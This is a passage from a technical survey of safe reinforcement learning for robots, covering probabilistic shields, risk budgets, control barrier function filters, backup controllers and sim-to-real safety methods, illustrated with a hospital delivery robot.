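Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which assumes that the robot will act as dangerously as possible after the current step. This rule bounds the total risk but may leave the robot with no allowed action. With a limit of 15%, for example, it blocks even slowing down at the first doorway, because the robot might then keep its speed at the second and bring the total risk to 19%. Slowing down at both doorways would keep the total at 10%, which is within the limit.

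### Why no shield can do both

A classical shield guarantees that every policy it is applied to becomes safe and that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that these two guarantees are incompatible when the safety limit is a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For any such limit, they construct a five-state problem in which no shield can provide both.

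Their example with a limit of 0.5 translates easily to the hospital. The robot enters a lift that takes it to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a careful route, which is free of risk, and a reckless route, which always ends in a collision. Consider three policies:

- Take the reckless route on floor 1 and the careful route on floor 2. The total risk is 50%, so this policy is safe.
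- Take the careful route on floor 1 and the reckless route on floor 2. This policy is also safe.
- Take the reckless route on both floors. The total risk is 100%.

Suppose the robot arrives on floor 1 and proposes the reckless route. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the reckless route on floor 2 to rule out the third policy, which interferes with the second. The risk depends on what the robot would do on both floors, but the shield observes only one of them.

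The proof assumes that the shield must work with any policy and receives only the path so far and the current choice. A shield that could inspect the whole policy in advance could calculate the policy's total risk, but the policy is often a neural network that changes throughout training.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then construct shields that keep one of the strong guarantees and weaken the other. Their *optimistic* shield adds up the extra risk that the robot has taken so far:

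$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big].$$

Here $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from state $s_k$, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the risk if the robot makes choice $d_k$ and then acts as safely as possible. $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to that point. The shield allows a choice if the sum stays within $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $\nu$ is the limit and $s_0$ the starting state.

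In the doorway example, this allowance is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Keeping speed at the first doorway uses 0.09. Keeping it at the second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it. In the lift example, the allowance is 0.5, and the reckless route uses exactly $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ on either floor. The shield therefore allows it on both floors, and the total risk is 100%. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

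The *pessimistic* shield starts from the most dangerous policy and gives the robot credit for acting more safely than that. It allows risky choices only once the credit is large enough to guarantee the limit. In the doorway example, the most dangerous policy has a risk of 27.1%, so the robot needs 7.1 percentage points of credit. Slowing down at the first doorway earns 8.1 points, so the robot may keep its speed at the second. In the lift example, the robot has no credit when it arrives, so the shield blocks the reckless route on both floors. This shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it can be far stricter than necessary.

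A shield is *saturated* if it guarantees the limit and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One such shield allows the reckless route on floor 1 only, and another allows it on floor 2 only. Others allow it with a probability of up to $p$ on floor 1 and up to $1-p$ on floor 2. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not give a way to compute one.

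They therefore approximate it from a log of the choices an agent has proposed. The algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the log in order and permits each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because permitting an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit a more useful one later.

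An online version updates the shield between runs, so the shield blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it in later runs. Updating during a run would break the guarantee. In the lift example, the shield would then allow the reckless route on whichever floor the robot had reached, because it would not yet have allowed the reckless route on the other floor.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The table gives results for an agent that ignores safety. Each entry is the probability of a violation, with the share of actions the shield allowed in brackets.

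| Test | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Built from logs | Built from logs, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) | 0% (2%) |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) | 4.4% (84%) |
| Drone, smaller model | 5% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 0.1% (21%) | 5.0% (26%) | 0% (21%) |
| Drone, smaller model | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) | 5.4% (24%) |
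| Drone, larger model | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) | 0% (16%) |

The additive δ-shield often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. On the larger drone model, it allowed more than the shield built from logs and still met the limit, but nothing guaranteed this result. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

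The online shield was usually almost as permissive as the offline shield, which is built from logs, though in the smaller drone test with a limit of 20% it allowed only 54% of actions. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second, far more than the ten a delivery robot needs. In most tests, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of logged data. All these guarantees assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

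### A risk budget that the learner divides

The theorem leaves open the possibility of giving the shield more information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a risk budget $q$ to the state. Whenever the learner chooses an action, it must also assign a budget $\alpha(s')$ to every state that might come next. For a single action $a$, the shield requires

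$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \;\text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. If the learner randomises between actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions.

In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the lift moves, a policy that is reckless only on floor 1 assigns a budget of 1 to that floor and 0 to the other. A policy that is reckless only on floor 2 does the opposite. Being reckless on both floors would need a budget of 1 for each, and their average would exceed 0.5, so the shield rules it out. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the learner has to set the budgets for both floors before it reaches either.

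The average budget can never rise, and an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1 because the risk there is already 1. This proves that a robot starting with a budget of $p$ has a probability of at most $p$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. The theorem covers every policy whose choice depends only on the current state and budget, including poor ones at the start of training. It limits the risk of each run, so 10,000 training runs with a limit of 1% may still include 100 violations on average.

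Sauté RL also adds a budget to the state, but it subtracts costs from the budget as they occur. Here the learner decides in advance where to take risks, which lets the shield preserve the best safe policy. If $\beta$ is approximate, the return approaches that policy's return as the approximation improves, provided that some policy meets the limit with a margin.

The method needs a finite model with known probabilities for everything relevant to safety, and an algorithm that approaches $\beta$ from above. Ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's risk from the risks of its successors, approaches $\beta$ from below, so it could understate the risk.

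Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with this shield on a media-streaming problem, four grid worlds and *Pac-Man*, and report that the agent stayed within the limit throughout. In the two bridge-crossing grids, the robot moved in a random wrong direction 4% of the time and was allowed a 1% chance of falling into lava. PPO without a shield immediately learned to go straight ahead, which was too risky. With the shield, PPO learned much more slowly but found the bridge in one grid and a way around the lava in the other.

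PPO-Lagrangian and CPO appeared to learn the constraints in these tests but did not achieve good rewards throughout. The comparison favours a method that starts with a model, because training lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, compared with ten million for the simpler robots in Safety Gym.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Nobody knows the exact probability that someone will step out of a doorway. A designer can estimate it from data, but a shield that treats the estimate as exact may allow too much risk. One solution is to replace each probability with a range. If an event has happened in a certain share of $n$ independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with confidence $1-\eta$, its true probability differs from that share by at most

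$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

After 1,000 passes through a doorway without a collision, the inequality gives an upper limit of about 5.1% on the probability of a collision, at 99% confidence. Reducing that limit to 1% takes about 26,500 collision-free passes. The inequality is loose for rare events, and an exact calculation for the same 1,000 passes gives a limit of about 0.46%. A full model has many such probabilities, and each needs a higher confidence level for all the ranges to be correct together.

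Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the risk budget to such ranges. Their model is a *robust* Markov decision process, in which an imagined adversary chooses the worst probabilities that the data allow. For a single action, the budget condition becomes

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\alpha(s') \le q,$$

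where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities for the next state.

The guarantee has two levels. With 99% confidence in the model and a 1% limit on risk, for example, a designer can be 99% confident that each run has at most a 1% chance of a violation. The remaining 1% of doubt is about whether the data are misleading. If they are, the risk may exceed the limit on every run.

The paper proves, under stated conditions, that the shield allows exactly those policies that are safe for every model in the set. As more data narrow the ranges, the shield becomes less strict. In the experiments, learners with this shield stayed safe in environments with unknown probabilities, whereas shields based on single estimates sometimes allowed violations. The learners' return also improved with more data. The data have to come from a simulator or from earlier runs made without the shield's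 protection.

### Learning the shield during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the robot learns its task (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The designer lists what can happen after each action, without the probabilities. The algorithm estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield, by default after every 1,000 runs. The shield allows an action if the robot could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

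Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. The robust choice can stop the robot from learning that an action is safe, because the robot collects no data on actions it never tries. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the robot choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps.

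Because of this exploration, the method cannot guarantee safety during training. Of the three estimators compared, only the one that uses Hoeffding's inequality has a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data. It needs more data than the others and is not the default. Even with exact probabilities, the shield ignores risks the robot has already taken, so it has the same problem as the δ-shield at the doorways.

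In five simulated environments, the final policies had average risks of about 4% in three, 0% in a fourth, and 8.3% in the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft that changed altitude at random. In that task, the learner often visited high-reward states, and the extra data narrowed the ranges for those states, which made them look safer than states it had rarely tried.

The length of the lookahead also affected both risk and reward. In one environment, the robot chose between two roads that each took 100 steps, one of which was more rewarding but dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy had a 40.1% risk of a violation. With 100 steps, the risk fell to zero and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

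### When the robot cannot observe the whole state

All these shields require the robot's current state, or at least the part of it that matters for safety. Suppose an open door hides a trolley from the camera, and the trolley may be in any of several positions. A shield can keep a list of all the states consistent with the readings so far and allow only actions that keep the robot safe whichever listed state is the true one. Finding these actions means solving the safety game over lists instead of single states. If the trolley can be in 500 positions, there are up to $2^{500}$ lists, or about $10^{150}$.

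This approach gives an absolute guarantee if the model includes every possible movement and sensor reading. But if the camera can miss a trolley in plain view, the possibility of a trolley always stays on the list, and the shield may again block nearly every action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that makes a policy safer using noisy sensor readings and safety rules written in a probabilistic logic. A simple way to do this is to multiply the policy's probability for each action by the estimated chance that the action is safe, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

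Suppose the policy overtakes with probability 80% and brakes with probability 20%. The camera gives a 70% chance that the lane is free, and braking is always safe. The adjusted probability of overtaking is $0.56/0.76$, or about 74%, and the chance of a collision falls from 24% to 22%. This kind of adjustment makes the policy safer but does not keep the risk below a chosen limit. The guarantee claimed in the paper is that learning converges, and it does not limit the probability of harm.

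## Filters for continuous motion

A motor command can have any value within a range, so a shield cannot list the allowed commands one by one. Rounding commands to a few levels makes the motion jerky and still leaves a long list, since an arm with seven joints and ten levels per joint has ten million possible commands. A safety filter works with the continuous range and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

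### Control barrier functions

To find the nearest safe command, the filter needs a way to test whether a command is safe. Let $h$ be a smooth function of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the basic test to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a well-behaved $h$, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there if and only if $h$ never decreases at the edge.

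A filter that applied this test only at the edge would do nothing until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. Some earlier methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which is much stricter than necessary. Ames and colleagues use a condition between these extremes:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (They also allow any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ in place of $\alpha h$.) Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The condition implies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.

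For many robots, the rate of change of the state $x$ depends linearly on the command $u$, so that $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The barrier condition is then linear in $u$ as well, and the filter can find the nearest safe command by solving a *quadratic program*:

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the policy's command and $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. A computer can solve this small problem at every control step without simulating the future, because a valid $h$ already accounts for it.

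### Driving at a wall

Suppose the delivery robot is 1.5 m from a wall and driving straight at it at 2 m/s, and it can brake at up to 2 m/s². Let $D$ be the distance, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking. A suitable barrier function is

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2} = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5.$$

The subtracted term is the stopping distance, so $h$ is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Since $\dot D = -v$ and $\dot v = -a$,

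$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{2}\,a = -2 + a.$$

The barrier condition becomes $a \ge 2 - 0.5\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes coasting, the filter brakes at exactly 1.5 m/s², and if it proposes braking at 1.8 m/s², the filter changes nothing. With $\alpha = 4$, the robot may coast but not accelerate.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. If the robot approaches at a steady 2 m/s, the filter starts to brake 3 m from the wall with $\alpha = 1$, and 1.5 m from it with $\alpha = 4$. A low value gives gentle braking and plenty of room for error, but the robot loses time near every obstacle. The filter interferes less with the policy when $\alpha$ is high, but the robot then brakes later and harder. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the older rule that $h$ may never decrease, which would force the robot to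 brake fully at any distance from the wall.

The calculation assumes that the filter acts continuously. At ten commands a second, the proof for barrier filters in *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) requires $\alpha$ to be less than 10. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20 and the robot is 1.15 m from the wall, so that $h = 0.15$. The condition allows the robot to coast, but in a tenth of a second it travels 0.2 m. This leaves $h = -0.05$, so the robot will hit the wall even if it brakes fully.

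Old sensor data can have the same effect. If the reading of 1.5 m is 0.3 seconds old, the robot is now 0.9 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists what a filter needs besides a correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

In theory, a barrier filter also drives the robot back if noise pushes it slightly out of the safe set. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, but it needs spare control power. In the wall example the robot has none, because a negative $h$ requires braking harder than 2 m/s².

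The designer cannot simply use the distance $D$ as the barrier function. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on the braking command, so the quadratic program would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe *exponential* barrier functions for such cases, which also use higher derivatives. For the distance, the condition is

$$\ddot D \ge -k_1 D - k_2 \dot D.$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 4$, a robot at 1.2 m and 2 m/s would have to brake at 3.2 m/s², which is harder than its brakes allow, although an ordinary emergency stop would take only 1 m.

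Ames and colleagues also give a way to construct $h$ that respects the limits of the motors. The designer chooses an evading manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and defines $h$ as the smallest clearance the robot would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions this is a valid barrier function, because the manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition. For full braking in front of a wall, this method gives the formula used above.

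### Other safe sets and fallbacks

Hsu and colleagues argue that all safety filters have the same structure. A monitor checks each proposed command, an intervention rule changes it if necessary, and both rely on a *fallback policy* that could keep the robot safe, though the filter may never use it. In the wall example, the fallback is full braking. The filter allows a command only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so if the fallback works at the start, it works at every later step, whatever the task policy proposes.

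**Reachability analysis** computes the largest possible safe set. If $g(x)$ is the present clearance, it works backwards in time with

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(x,u,d)$ is now the next state and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind or a slippery floor. Once the calculation has converged, $V(x)$ is the smallest clearance the robot can guarantee if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set contains all states where $V$ is not negative. For the wall and perfect brakes, $V$ equals $h$. If a wet floor may reduce the braking to 1.5 m/s², the guaranteed gap falls from 0.5 m to about 0.17 m.

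The usual reachability filter does nothing until a command would make $V$ negative. It then switches to the best safe command, so the robot may oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as it may with a post-shield. The bigger problem is the size of the calculation, which usually requires a grid over all states. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has $10^{12}$ points, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

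**Backup controllers** avoid the need to calculate the whole safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) simulates one step of the learned policy's command and then a backup policy such as braking. If the backup would keep the robot safe from there, the filter allows the command. Otherwise it uses the backup immediately, which the previous check confirmed is safe. In the wall example, if the learned policy keeps commanding the robot to coast, the filter allows two steps and then brakes fully from a distance of 1.1 m.

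This check assumes an exact model. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) extend the check to random disturbances with a known distribution. They simulate many runs to estimate how far the robot may stray from its planned path, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. They tested the method in simulation on a cart balancing a pole and on a particle moving among random obstacles.

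A braking backup also works in a building the robot has not mapped. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot stays safe if it accepts only commands after which it can still stop within the space it already knows to be free. A delivery robot that can see only 0.5 m of free floor before a corner would have to slow to about 1.4 m/s. The proof covers only static surroundings, so a person could still step out from behind the corner into the robot's path.

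**Predictive filters** plan a new fallback at every step. They search for command sequences that avoid all failures and end in a known safe set, such as standing still, and choose the one whose first command is closest to the policy's. To allow for disturbances, the planner keeps extra distance from every obstacle. If it finds no plan, the robot can continue with the last plan it found. Predictive filters are more flexible than a fixed backup because the planner might find a way around an obstacle, but the optimisation can be too slow for robots with many joints or complicated constraints.

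**A learned safety layer** replaces the equations of motion with data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, start with a measurable *safety signal* $c$ that must stay below a limit $C$, such as a temperature. A neural network learns how strongly each part of the command $u$ affects the next value of the signal:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + w(s)^\top u.$$

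The nearest command that keeps the predicted value within the limit is then

$$u^* = u_\pi - \lambda\, w(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{c(s) + w(s)^\top u_\pi - C}{w(s)^\top w(s)}\Big).$$

With several limits, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest $\lambda$. This is exact if at most one limit affects the command at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for obstacle avoidance, because usually only one obstacle is closest.

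The layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. In ten runs of each task, no evaluation episode with the layer ended in a violation. Without it, a considerable share did, even with the best of six settings for a penalty on coming near the boundaries. In the two spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 episodes of random commands per task from which the network had learned, which could also end in a violation.

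The layer predicts only one step ahead, which is a weakness for heavy robots. In the wall example, full braking for a tenth of a second changes the robot's position by only 1 cm compared with coasting, but the robot needs 1 m to stop. A layer that limited only the distance at the next step would intervene far too late. Dalal and colleagues tightened the limits slightly in their tests so that the layer would act earlier. The delivery robot would need a margin of at least its stopping distance.

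| Method | What the designer supplies | Computation | Guarantee | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid $h$ | A small quadratic program for each command | The robot stays where $h \ge 0$ if the model is correct | No valid $h$ is known, or control is too slow |
| Reachability | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | A grid over all states, before use | The largest safe set, up to numerical error | More than about six state variables |
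| Backup controller | A model, a backup policy and a small safe set | One or more simulated runs for each command | Safe if the model is exact, or with high probability if sampled | A weak backup causes constant intervention |
| Predictive filter | A model, bounds on disturbances and a final safe set | A planning problem for each command | Safe for all disturbances within the bounds | Planning takes too long |
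| Learned safety layer | Logged data and a safety signal | One formula for each command | None | Momentum, or several limits at once |

### Learning behind a filter

A filter that corrects commands creates the same credit-assignment problem as a post-shield. If the policy proposes coasting towards the wall and the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s², an ordinary learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to coasting. Any other proposal with less braking than that would have had the same result, so the algorithm also has no basis for ranking these proposals.

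Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, point out that the algorithm then keeps exploring around a policy the robot never carries out. Their remedy is to add the filter's earlier corrections to the policy. In training round $k$, the robot carries out

$$u_k = u_{\theta_k} + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} u_j^{\text{filter}} + u_k^{\text{filter}},$$

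where $u_{\theta_k}$ is the output of the policy network and the other terms are corrections. If the network first proposed coasting and the filter added 1.5 m/s² of braking, the next round of learning starts from 1.5 and tries commands around it. Storing every earlier correction would take too much computation, so a second network learns their sum. This approximation loses the paper's bound on performance, but it does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter still checks the final command.

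The filter uses a rough model of the robot and estimates the model's error from data, with a range of uncertainty. It then chooses commands that are safe for every error in that range. By the theorem, the robot stays safe with the probability that the range contains the true error. A range of two standard deviations contains it with a probability of about 95% at a single state, so a whole run would need a wider range. If no command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter allows the smallest possible violation.

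Cheng and colleagues tested the method with two learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. The first task was to keep a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright, although the filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Both filtered learners stayed within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward, while the unfiltered ones often exceeded the limit. At first the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. In the example runs from the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene.

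In the second task, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours. The filtered learners never broke this rule, whereas almost all trials without a filter included collisions. DDPG did not learn to drive well even with the filter, but it still kept its distance. Cheng and colleagues did not test a learner with the same filter but without the added corrections, so these comparisons show the value of the whole method but not how much the remedy for wrong credit contributed.

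As with a shield, the robot may come to rely on the filter. For example, it may learn to drive at full speed towards every wall, which can cause rough braking even though the filter always stops it in time. One remedy is the small penalty for interventions that Krasowski and colleagues tested. Another is to include the reachability value $V$ in the reward, so that the reward falls as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. According to Hsu and colleagues, this reduced interventions and helped learning in one experiment. Dalal and colleagues found that their spaceship needed fewer corrections as training went on, even without such a change to the reward.

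Like shields, filters can slow exploration. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in ATACOM, a safety layer that steers commands along the edge of the safe set. Near a wall, ATACOM weakens motion away from the wall as well as towards it, so the robot has trouble leaving. Their version ignores a limit unless the command would bring the robot closer to it. They report much faster learning in several simulated control tasks and better final performance in some. With a perfect model, their version keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee.

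### Finding a barrier for a complex robot

The main objection to barrier functions is that the theory assumes a valid $h$ is already known. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption of their own method. Hsu and colleagues find that existing ways to construct barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of robots and scale poorly. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a safety filter to assisted race driving, likewise describes filters as computationally challenging to construct for systems with many state variables.

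It is usually easy to find some valid safe set, but harder to find one large enough for useful work. A wheeled robot that is standing still and touching nothing can stay safe in a static building by never moving, but then it cannot deliver medicines. For a wheeled robot, the braking manoeuvre gives a good safe set. A walking robot in mid-step cannot simply brake, because it might fall over.

Engineers can sometimes design a barrier by hand for one part of a task. Ames and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot walking across stepping stones. Two barrier functions keep the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, which guides it onto the next stone. Computers can also search for a polynomial $h$, which has worked for lane keeping and cruise control. This search requires polynomial equations of motion, and the designer has to solve it in stages because some of the unknowns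 are multiplied together.

Neural networks can represent more complicated barriers. Some methods learn $h$ from expert demonstrations or from examples of safe and unsafe states. Others approximate the reachability value without a grid, and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses such learned solutions as smooth barrier functions. However, a network that is correct at every training point may be wrong between them. One method that Hsu and colleagues review checks the learned function after training, using limits on how quickly it can change. They warn that a filter based on a learned value function does not guarantee safety without such a check.

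A more convincing answer is to train a network as the fallback policy and check it while the robot runs. Before each command, the filter calculates all the states the robot could reach under the fallback, for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. It allows the command only if all of those states are safe. A badly trained network makes the filter intervene more often but does not make the robot unsafe. The designer still has to supply a model with correct bounds, and the filter may block some safe commands because the calculation can overestimate the set of reachable states.

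*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded transitions instead of equations of motion. From these it estimates a set of states from each of which some policy can keep the robot in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The designer must provide an initial safe set and a list of features that determine the transition probabilities, and the robot must choose from a finite list of actions. The confidence guarantee applies to a set chosen before looking at the data. If the algorithm uses the same data to search for the set, or keeps updating the set while the robot learns, the result is only a candidate and needs separate certification.

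## Safe learning on real robots

The model behind a shield or filter can match a simulated environment exactly, but it never exactly matches a real robot, because brakes wear, tyres slip and commands arrive late. Most of the methods covered so far have only simulated results, though Kim and Oh also tested theirs on a wheeled Jackal robot.

Some researchers train a policy entirely in simulation and then run it on the robot without further learning (*zero-shot transfer*). Others let the robot keep learning from real runs, so every training mistake happens on real equipment. Simulation is also much faster. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) completed five million training steps in less than an hour on one graphics card, which would take a robot at 60 commands a second about 23 hours.

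### No margin for model error

A policy gains nothing by being safer than its limit requires, so training tends to push it up to the limit. Suppose the simulated delivery robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it can stop from 2 m/s in 1 m, and the policy learns to start braking 1.05 m from a wall. If the real robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s², it needs 1.25 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.8 m/s.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training in many simulators with different friction, mass and motor strength. But the policy then only has to meet the limit on average across the simulators. Suppose half of the simulated floors are wet, and the policy has no collisions on dry floors and 0.2 per run on wet ones. The average is 0.1, which meets the limit, but on a wet hospital floor the robot has twice as many collisions as allowed.

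As and colleagues prove a bound on the difference:

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average expected cost over the simulators, $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which expected future cost changes with the state. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected number of future collisions changes by at most 0.1 per metre ($L = 0.1$), and the robot's simulated position is off by 1 cm per step ($D = 0.01$). The second term is then $99 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.1$, so a robot that just meets a limit of 0.1 in simulation might have nearly twice as many collisions in reality.

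### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real robot. As and colleagues use the disagreement between simulators instead:

1. The algorithm draws a set of simulators with different physical parameters and runs the policy in each.
2. At every step, it tries the same command from the same state in $n$ further simulators and compares the $n$ next states.
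3. It adds up the variances of all the components of the next state, multiplies the sum by a constant $\lambda$, and adds the result to the cost of that step.
4. It trains the policy on this higher cost, with the original limit and any algorithm for cost limits.

For example, three simulators might model the robot's maximum braking as 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 m/s². If the robot coasts at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second, all three predict the same speed. If it brakes fully, they predict 1.84, 1.80 and 1.76 m/s, and this disagreement is penalized. Braking half as hard takes twice as many steps, but the predictions have a quarter of the variance at each step, so the total penalty is halved. The penalty therefore favors braking early and gently, which leaves a margin in case the real brakes are weak.

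The method is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. As and colleagues show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists if the mismatch is bounded, but a designer with no real data cannot confirm that the chosen value is large enough. The simulators may also all make the same mistake, such as leaving out a delay in the brakes, and their disagreement would not reveal it. The method can still help. In one simulated test where the training simulators left out some of a race car's physics, SPiDR was the only one of four methods that met the limit.

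As and colleagues then tested policies on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow movement commands. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. On the car, the more cautious policies also earned a higher return, because the faster ones often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of return between simulation and reality.

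With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an existing method for training policies that tolerate model error, it completed 12% of trials and fell in the others. RAMU used its default settings, so tuning might improve its results.

### Falling back on a known safe policy

A policy that stops learning when it leaves the simulator cannot correct the simulator's mistakes. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let a race car learn from real driving. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a *prior policy*, which is safe but slow and comes from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step of a real run:

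1. The learner proposes a command.
2. The algorithm takes the cost of the run so far and adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot carries out this command and then follows the prior policy.
3. If the total is below the limit, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise it follows the prior policy.

In symbols, the robot may carry out command $a_t$ if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

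The estimate $\hat Q$ comes from several neural networks that predict the robot's motion, with a penalty added where they disagree. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions. The networks predict 0.05 collisions if the delivery robot overtakes a trolley and then follows the prior policy, and the penalty for disagreement is 0.07. The total of 0.12 exceeds the limit, so the prior policy takes over and keeps the robot behind the trolley. Once the networks have more data and the penalty has fallen to 0.03, the robot may overtake.

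The learner practises in the learned model of the robot, where collisions do no harm. If a practice run reaches a point where the prior policy would take over, the run ends and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. This encourages the learner to avoid triggering the prior policy whenever it can safely earn more by itself. In simulations of two tasks, costs stayed high when practice runs did not end this way. The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, since data from those states improve the model most.

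Braking would be a simpler fallback. In a simulated navigation task, a method that started from the same prior policy and fell back on braking also met the limit but learned more slowly. Learners that started from scratch did not converge within 200 runs, whichever fallback they used. A prior policy that can already do part of the task therefore helps with learning as well as safety.

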